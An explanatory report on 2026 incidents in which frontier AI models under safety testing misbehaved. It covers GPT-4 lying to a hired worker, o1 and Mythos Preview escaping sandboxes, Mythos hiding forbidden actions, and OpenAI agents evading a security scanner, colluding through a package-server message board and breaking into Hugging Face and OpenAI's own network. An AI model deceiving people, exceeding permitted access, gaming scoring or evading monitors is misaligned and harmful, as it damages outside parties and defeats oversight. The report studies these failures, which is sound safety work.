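# Accidents during safety testing of new frontier AI models

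## Why testing a new model can itself cause harm

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, test a new model's abilities and behaviour before the public can use it. This pre-release testing is meant to show what the model can do and which protections it needs. In the summer of 2026 the tests themselves caused serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, each disclosed that models under test had attacked, or tried to attack, outsiders' computer systems. UK AISI also disclosed that an agent had tried to deceive real people.

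Most testing takes place inside the companies that develop the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started its cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with 40 exercises and added harder ones as its models improved, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Developers also give models to outside testers. These include Irregular, a company that builds and runs test environments for Anthropic, METR, an independent research organisation, and UK AISI. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, ExecutiveGov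 reported.

Developers join the American scheme voluntarily. Under a presidential order of June 2026, they can give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from November that would make such reviews mandatory. The American centre, now called CAISSI, is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

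### One run from start to finish

Most of the 2026 incidents began with a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the player must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Human security specialists have long competed in these exercises, and testers reused many of their puzzles for AI. In a test, the player is an agent, a model that works through many steps on its own using tools such as a command line. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

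A run starts with a prompt. The example in UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's free testing software, describes the model as a capture-the-flag player, gives the format of the flag, and asks the model to explore the system and submit what it finds. The task description that follows can be little more than the name of the file that contains the flag, as in one challenge from Inspect Evals' *InterCode* collection. If the target is on another machine, the prompt also gives that machine's network name, as in *Cybench* (2024), the set of 40 challenges that Anthropic started with.

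The prompt is also the obvious place to state which systems and actions the test permits, but testers often left this out. In the runs that went wrong, Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. UK AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that safety-trained models needed that instruction.

A typical test set-up rewards an agent that keeps trying. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one in which the agent had five tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and a tool for submitting the flag. At each step the model wrote some reasoning and called a tool, and the testing software ran the call and returned the output to the model. If the model replied without calling a tool, the software automatically sent a message urging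 it to carry on and use its best judgement. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or used up 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

All the agent's commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. In Inspect, the model and the control software run outside the sandbox, and the software passes each command in. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three separate settings: which tools the agent has, how firmly the sandbox separates it from the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. A tester can isolate the agent from the host and still leave its network access unrestricted. Larger exercises replace the single target with a cyber range, a simulated computer network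 built for practice, but the loop stays the same.

The version of Cybench used in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) has crude scoring. The agent gets three tries, and a program checks whether the submitted text contains the flag, ignoring capitalization. A match earns the point regardless of how the agent got the flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a known flaw in real software and asks it to turn that flaw into a working attack. After the flag check, another AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the intended flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. In most of the other cases, the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it.

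Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Using a neighbouring bug is a mild form, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign of skill. But it means testers of the strongest models cannot assume that an agent will take the route they planned.

Each run leaves a transcript, the stored record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. The reasoning is the chain of thought, which the model writes before it acts and which may not reflect everything that drives its behaviour. Investigators can also use a transcript for resampling, in which they restart the model from a chosen point, often with edited evidence, to see whether it behaves differently. But transcripts accumulate quickly. In UK AISI's study, nine models made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, most of them between 100 and 800 messages long. When Anthropic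 searched its records in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to go through, and the earliest break-ins it found had gone unnoticed since April.

### Why testers switch protections off

A released model usually has two kinds of protection. It has been trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers flag or block dangerous inputs or outputs. In tests with reduced safeguards, developers usually turn off the classifiers but leave the trained refusals in place, as in the Anthropic incidents. For some tests, developers also keep "helpful-only" versions without the safety training.

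Testers turn off a model's classifiers to measure the most it can do. In the ExploitGym tests, GPT-5.5 completed 120 attacks with the classifiers off. Wang and colleagues then switched OpenAI's default classifiers back on. These stopped the agent before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it got no further than looking around. A tester who saw only these results would have concluded that the model could not attack anything, when a thief with a copy of it, or a user who found a way past the classifiers, could still use it for attacks.

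Refusals also distort test results. In UK AISI's transcript study, one model did almost nothing but refuse in about 30% of its runs, so the testers could not tell whether it was able to solve those tasks. Government testers ask for unprotected models for the same reason. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes CAISI studying models with reduced or removed safeguards. Researchers without that access have to use substitutes. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, for example, used a set of chemistry questions in place of a test of the unprotected model.

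There are good reasons to test models without safeguards, but doing so removes the protection most likely to stop an attack in progress. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the July incidents, and concedes that running without them is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Once that configuration was wrong, only the model's own judgement could keep it from accessing a stranger's computer.

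### Making a test safe before knowing the result

Before a test has shown what a model can do, testers have to decide how strong the sandbox must be, whether to allow internet access and how closely to watch the model. Anthropic said that safety testing of a model happens before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". UK AISI had made a similar point earlier, when it released its sandboxing tools, saying that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals its testers never gave it.

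Earlier models are a poor guide to what a new model can do. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks and Claude Mythos Preview, from the same company, solved 157. Given six hours per task, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new solutions well after two hours. A sandbox that seemed more than secure enough for the weaker model might not contain the stronger one. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and its *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

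Cutting a test off from the internet limits what it can measure. The maintainers of the InterCode collection dropped 22 of its original 100 challenges because they need the internet. UK AISI deliberately left the connection open, since a human attacker would have one and the agents needed to download tools. OpenAI tried a compromise. According to its technical report on its July incident, agents could install software only through an internal server that held copies of public packages, but they used that server to get out of the test environment.

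Testers also may not know whether a task can be solved at all. Wang and colleagues have no known solution for many of their 898 tasks. Anthropic warns that agents facing an offline target or a broken task often look for other ways to finish, and UK AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks lead models to use more transgressive methods. An impossible task is therefore a safety problem as well as a bad measurement.

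### The kinds of accident

Six kinds of accident matter here:

- Someone leaves an internet connection open by mistake. This is a misconfiguration, a set-up error that makes a test environment differ from what its operators intended. One such error in Irregular's environment let Claude models reach the internet and break into the systems of three organisations.
- An agent has permission to use the internet and goes beyond the scope of the test. In 10 of 122 runs at UK AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.
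- An agent breaks the sandbox from inside. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 and went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- A harmless-looking task leads an agent to real people or their accounts. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent with a spreadsheet to complete could not open the files it needed, and tried to break into the package server to get at them. Days later another agent, looking for a missing protein file, used an access token that a Hugging Face user had left exposed online.
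- People gain access to a model they should not have.
- A biology or chemistry test produces dangerous information, which then spreads.

The organisations whose tests went wrong have documented the first three well. OpenAI's account also describes the spreadsheet and protein cases, though both happened in training runs, where a model practises tasks in a sandbox much like those used for testing.

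There is less evidence on unauthorised access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic had planned to give the model to a limited number of companies for testing. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. In a statement carried in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026), Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. The episode shows how outside testing can increase the risk, because each additional partner adds people and systems through which someone might reach the model.

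The risk from dangerous biology or chemistry results is still mostly hypothetical, and none of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed that summer involved them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how much a model helps a novice with work that could be used for good or harm. If a model does alarmingly well on such a test, its answers are themselves hazardous and the testers have to guard them. The closest to a real case was an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In later tests, to satisfy a grader, the model gave advice on building bioweapons. A person would have to obtain such advice and act on it before it hurt anyone, whereas a hacking agent with a network connection can do harm without anyone's help.

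That is one reason why most public cases come from cyber tests. Anthropic gives two more: these tests favor persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behavior turns up. Some of the imbalance may also come from where people looked, since Anthropic's July search covered only cybersecurity runs. When it later scanned recent internal tests, including other kinds, it found misconfigurations that models had used, but no harm to outside systems. Cyber tests are probably the most dangerous kind, but the spreadsheet agent case shows that other tests can't be assumed safe.

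### An earlier warning

The idea that a model can be dangerous before release predates these incidents. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) criticized safety policies built around a check just before launch. METR argued that such a check suits cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, and the model itself might pursue goals nobody intended, even during training. People who work with dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology must take strict precautions long before any product exists, and METR wanted the same for AI. It called for earlier tests, better security and monitoring inside the companies, and more openness about unreleased models. It still considered pre-release testing necessary, but not sufficient.

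METR was right about the timing, but it had imagined a different mechanism, in which agents sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's control. Anthropic saw no sign in its July incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own; Claude was trying to finish the exercise it had been set. METR also did not list the tests themselves among the dangers. Its advice to test earlier still makes sense, but testing earlier puts less familiar models into the sandbox, so it depends on the containment that failed in 2026.

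By August of that year, UK AISI had reached a similar view from its own experience, warning that capable agents in a research setting may cause harm by acting beyond their authorised scope. METR had meanwhile begun to assess models that companies were still using only internally. In a podcast recorded in May 2026, Rob Wiblin said that, as part of this work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil Claude and looking for ways to launch a rogue AI there without getting caught.

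## Early warnings: GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview

The first well-known case came from a test of GPT-4. Before releasing the model in March 2023, OpenAI gave access to early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 could act on its own to make money, set up copies of itself on new servers and avoid shutdown. The team connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included hiding its traces on a server and tricking a chosen person with a fraudulent message. The task that became famous involved a real worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs.

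### GPT-4 and the hired worker

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* briefly describes a test in which GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer.

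This short version makes GPT-4 look more capable than it was. The excerpt drew more attention than the testers at ARC Evals had expected, and they published most of the exchange in *The TaskRabbit example*. The testers had helped GPT-4 at almost every stage. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, named a paid service that could, and instructed it to hire a human to open an account there. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, an email address, a phone number, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model directed and described each page to it in text. The researcher was forgiving when the model's commands were ambiguous.

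GPT-4 wrote the job advertisement itself, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account in about 15 minutes. The login page then showed another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed giving it to another copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. The researcher replaced that line with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, so GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot. The worker's answer was correct, but the site showed another CAPTCHA. When GPT-4 returned to the chat, the worker asked whether it was a robot.

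Nobody suggested the lie, but the testers had already given GPT-4 a false identity, and the worker might have refused to help if it had answered honestly. Lying was therefore close to the role they had assigned it. The lie also gained nothing, because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 had thanked the worker, left a five-star review, added a 10% tip and returned to the login page. The researcher did not want to press the worker any further and ended the test.

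OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tried were "ineffective" at replicating on their own. ARC could not train the model further for the task and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. METR later asked people not to describe the work as an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes it as an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to share the findings with outsiders and no formal expectation that they would affect the release. In its next study, ARC Evals stopped helping agents that got stuck and stepped in only to get past refusals.

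The test is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone, but better evidence of how the testers behaved. They deliberately put an unreleased model in touch with a stranger who had not agreed to take part. A researcher relayed every message, including the lie, and could have stopped the exchange at any point. By 2026, agents sent their own commands, with no researcher in between.

### o1 and the offline target

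In September 2024 OpenAI published the system card for o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. In one test, a capture-the-flag task, a bug kept the target from starting. ZME Science described what the model did next, quoting OpenAI's report.

o1 first treated the failure as a network problem and scanned the network. It found no such problem, but it did find a misconfiguration. Someone had left open the controls of Docker, the software that ran the test's containers, which are isolated compartments for programs. o1 used those controls to list the containers, located the broken target and tried to work out what was wrong with it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the target with an altered command that printed out the flag. The task had been to find and exploit a weakness in a server, and o1 got the flag without doing so.

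OpenAI called the behaviour benign because its test infrastructure did not rely for its security on the boundary that o1 had crossed, so the system as a whole remained secure. It also said that the steps o1 took were ordinary administration and troubleshooting, of the kind it expects its models to perform. Max Schwarzer, a researcher at the company, picked the episode as a favourite among "o1's best moments" in a post that appears in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test*. Schwarzer wrote that the model had broken out of its virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. ZME Science's account describes more modest steps, in which o1 took over the software that managed the containers and touched only OpenAI's own test equipment.

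OpenAI warned that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power-seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or access, because these steps help with almost any goal. Here, o1's goal was to get a flag, and control over the host's containers was useful for getting it.

The first of OpenAI's reasons is sound, but it concerns the test equipment and holds only while there is another barrier behind the one the model has crossed. The second is weaker. An administrator may well restart a server that is down, but a contestant in a hacking exercise who restarts it to make it print the answer is cheating, even if the commands are routine.

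Several features of this small case recurred in 2026. The task was broken, so the agent had no legitimate way to finish it. An operator's mistake left another way open, and the agent used it without stopping to report the fault. The usual scoring would have awarded the point. The main difference is that the 2024 mistake gave the agent access to some containers on the same host, while the 2026 mistake, in Irregular's test environment, gave access to the open internet.

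### Claude Mythos Preview: told to escape

Anthropic's best-known model escape happened because a tester asked the model to escape. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, describes the incident. The model in the test was an earlier version that Anthropic's staff were already using internally, not the final version that went to outside partners.

Anthropic runs automated audits in which an investigator model plays out scenarios with the model under study. In one audit, the investigator, acting as the user, gave Mythos Preview a secured sandbox computer and told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to reach only a few preset online services. Mythos Preview used a multi-step attack, which Anthropic calls "moderately sophisticated", to gain broad internet access, and then emailed the researcher.

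All of that was within the instructions. But Mythos Preview also posted details of its method, unasked, on several hard-to-find but public websites. Anthropic interprets the posts as an effort to demonstrate success and calls them concerning. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the title of *Incident 1613* is about the posts, and the escape appears only in the description. That emphasis seems right, because the test was meant to find out whether the model had a dangerous skill, and the escape showed that it did, whereas the posts put a description of a working attack outside the testers' control.

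The sandbox was separate from the machines that ran the model, and Anthropic stresses that Mythos Preview did not show that it could reach the company's internal systems or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, which it would need to run anywhere else. Outside testers found that an early version was very good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws or set-up errors, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

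The model had been asked to escape in the sandbox test, but it also sometimes got around network restrictions during training without being asked. Anthropic found this when it had an automated system review several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model used the same technique as in the sandbox test, in order to download data that would let it take a shortcut on a task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case that Anthropic saw, the model used its access only to complete the task.

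It also widened its access inside the training environment when something blocked it, for instance by recovering information that had been deliberately hidden for the task. The review flagged this in about 0.2% of episodes. Prompting the model not to do this sort of thing did not always work.

Anthropic staff saw similar behaviour when they used early versions for their own work, and the company counted a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it put internal material on a public GitHub page, against the wishes of the employee it was working for. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions appeared to recognise that an action was forbidden, took it anyway and then tried to hide it. The model most often tried to get around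 restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for a task or when a bug or an outage blocked it, much like o1's situation.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using bad means to finish tasks users had given it, and that it had no hidden goal. This explanation is convincing for the downloads and the shutdowns, but it fits the public posts less well, since they did nothing to help with the task. The model may have made them because it had an exaggerated idea of what would count as success, but that is a guess.

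Anthropic had tried to catch problems before its staff began using the model. For the first time, it held a new model back from agentic work for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and the first early version went into internal use on February 24. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. In a later review, Anthropic said it had missed this behaviour because the tests did not press the model hard enough in long sessions, the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in a small sample, and the short deadline drew attention to blatant failures. The company acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it began using them.

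Anthropic changed the training several times in response. It reports that the final version still takes reckless shortcuts when little is at stake, but has shown none of the severe misbehaviour. The company says this version is its best-aligned model so far, but probably also the one that poses the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom and checked on it less often because it usually did well.

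### The limited release

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software and restricted them to cybersecurity work. The main reason was the model's skill at hacking. In testing, it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to have that ability before attackers could use it. The company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction.

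Anthropic's warning to its partners had more to do with the sandbox episode. The company urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. It added that an automatic safety mode in Claude Code, its coding product, reduces the risk but probably does not remove it.

A limited release mainly protects against misuse by customers. It could not have prevented the incidents above, because they involved early versions and nearly all happened inside Anthropic.

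### OpenAI's model that posted to GitHub

Three months later, OpenAI disclosed an escape that nobody had requested. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes an internal general-purpose model that can work on a problem for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry question from 1946. Most of the post concerns limited internal use, but the GitHub incident happened during a test, which OpenAI describes as an internal evaluation.

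The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox was designed to block outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made a public submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

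OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus found the submission and built on its idea. No one was hurt, and the contest arguably benefited. But OpenAI could not take the result back, and the same would have been true if the model had published something dangerous.

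Unlike many of the other 2026 tests, this one had a stated limit and a sandbox to enforce it, and the model got past both. The conflict between the two sets of instructions may have contributed, and the length of the work may have too, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

In a second example, the model was working on a problem to which other systems had submitted successful but private solutions. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model found a way past it and openly said it was doing so, both to the user and in its reasoning. According to OpenAI, each step could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

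OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, much as Anthropic's 24-hour review had. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and wrote on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. The next day, OpenAI announced that models under test had broken out of their environment without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

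## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Over four days in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. By then, agents at OpenAI had been getting around their sandbox limits for about two months, and staff had seen signs of it at least three times.

### The test and the package server

The test was ExploitGym, the set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI ran it on several models, two of which took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose classifiers OpenAI had turned off for the test. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff had access to it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*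 (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart. The agents installed software from an internal package server running Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from the internet and stores them.

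This arrangement had two weaknesses. Artifactory was itself online, so an agent that gained control of it could reach the internet. The agents also all used the same server, and until early July the same login, so one agent could leave files there for others to find.

OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement, on July 21. It was designed to be, but agents had already found a way out in May.

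### Two months of warnings

The first known file an agent wrote to Artifactory dates from April 20. The messages began on May 12, when an agent in a training run could not get the protein file it needed. It guessed that another agent might have a copy, and left a note on the server that named the file and ended "upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own requests. Over time, agents came to use the package server as a message board. The shared login let them do this without exploiting a security flaw.

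On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. The same day, other agents, which had limited web access, found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay there for more web requests. Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

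On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory, and created two administrator accounts for themselves. They were later able to run their own commands on the server. On June 27, a security tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

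OpenAI's hardest decision to defend before the break-in was letting the agents keep their administrator access for another week after June 27. Someone might have taken a stray note in May for a curiosity, but on June 27 responders knew that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and using the package server to get at other machines.

The agents lost control of the server, Artifactory, only because they overloaded it. It went down late on July 4. When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had rebuilt it without the shared login and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. The rebuild also wiped the agents' message board as a side effect. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*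 (2026) that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were talking to each other. What the responders had learned on June 27 evidently had not reached them. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 with the same models.

OpenAI published that post and its technical report on August 26. It accepts slightly more blame in the post, where it writes that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, rather than "could have" as in the report. Given what the responders knew on June 27, "should have" is fairer.

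### The break-in

About a day after the repairs, just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. That afternoon they started a new message board by creating folders whose names contained the messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and METR estimates that roughly 1,200 of them had used the main board by July 13.

On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls stopped the second one from going online directly, so it exploited further flaws in Artifactory to get online. Other agents found that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left an application for CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, open to anyone on the internet. They took over the application and used it as a base for later attacks. They also found a leaked login for an account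 at a service that OpenAI calls only Organization 1, and began storing stolen credentials and attack files there.

The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents could use these to upload material to the site as if they were ordinary users. Early on July 11, one of them uploaded a dataset that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's data-processing system. At 04:38 UTC a Hugging Face machine returned confidential information, including credentials for the production systems that run the company's live service. Within half an hour the production credentials were on the message board.

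Hundreds of agents now stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, an agent used another previously unknown flaw to run its own command on a Hugging Face machine for the first time. Others then spread from machine to machine. OpenAI calculates that they went from having access to that one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked machines) in less than 13 hours.

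About 700 agents took part in the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part, but they repeated one of the break-ins on a different Hugging Face machine, and another GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. So a model already on the market could carry out at least part of the attack with its classifiers turned off.

Many of the runs ended together around the start of July 12, and METR does not know why. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

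### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying server. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases, internal network, code repositories and staff messaging system. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data, including a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account. They also copied some private data into public repositories on the site. In one case, they encrypted a private archive before uploading it.

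The most dangerous step may have come on July 13, when agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and submitted a draft of the change for approval. Nobody approved it, and it never reached the live product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. The company also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. Other companies build on what they download from Hugging Face, so a hidden change could have spread to them. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on July 16, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data.

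The damage elsewhere was smaller. In an update on July 28, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. The models had also entered a few accounts during other tests. Modal said its own platform was "not compromised in any way", and OpenAI agrees that the agents broke into a customer's application, which required no login. In *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, the Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer compares some of these cases to walking through a front door that the owner had left open.

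### Inside OpenAI's own network

The agents attacked OpenAI as well. From July 9, some of them tried to replace a trusted component of a hacking test with a version they controlled. They got the altered version into Artifactory's store, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine had loaded it. On July 13, agents used another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to steal the key that the program uses to approve administrators. With the key, they could make themselves administrators at any time.

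OpenAI did not notice until July 19, six days later. By then a third model was involved, another internal model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release. Its agents found the key and some code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents then took full control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also opened connections that may have exposed part of the company's internal research systems to the internet.

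The monitoring tool sent an alert at 12:03 UTC, but much of the damage happened after that. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read the secrets at 14:43 and took over an underlying server at 15:59. At 17:34, an agent solved the hacking challenge it had been given, this time with a real attack on the target software. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

There is less evidence for this episode than for the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover anything after July 13, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened on July 19. OpenAI is also the only source for what its staff saw in May.

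### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, when the language model system it uses to sort security alerts flagged the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyze the attackers' logs. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports a final count of roughly 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, and says the intruder spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

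Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. OpenAI had turned off similar filters for the attacking agents. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had reported the attack to the police but did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, wanting to know whether its own data was safe.

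Even the July 19 alert did not at first reveal the link to Hugging Face, because it concerned OpenAI's own servers. On July 20, responders searched files from the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and made this public on July 21.

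Hugging Face had found the break-in, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI's announcement said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which fits the activity in OpenAI's own cluster. If the agents had left OpenAI's servers alone on July 19, the company might have taken much longer to find out that they were behind the break-in.

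### Accounts that conflict with OpenAI's

OpenAI first said that its agents had broken in to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and Hugging Face also thought that was their goal. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In August, OpenAI gave an account closer to METR's and added that the break-in had not improved the agents' scores.

In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argues that describing the agents as rogue shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI. Cools says that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed the instructions in its prompt. Cools is right about the safeguards, but the claim about the instructions is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that they told each agent to attack its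 target only through one specified flaw.

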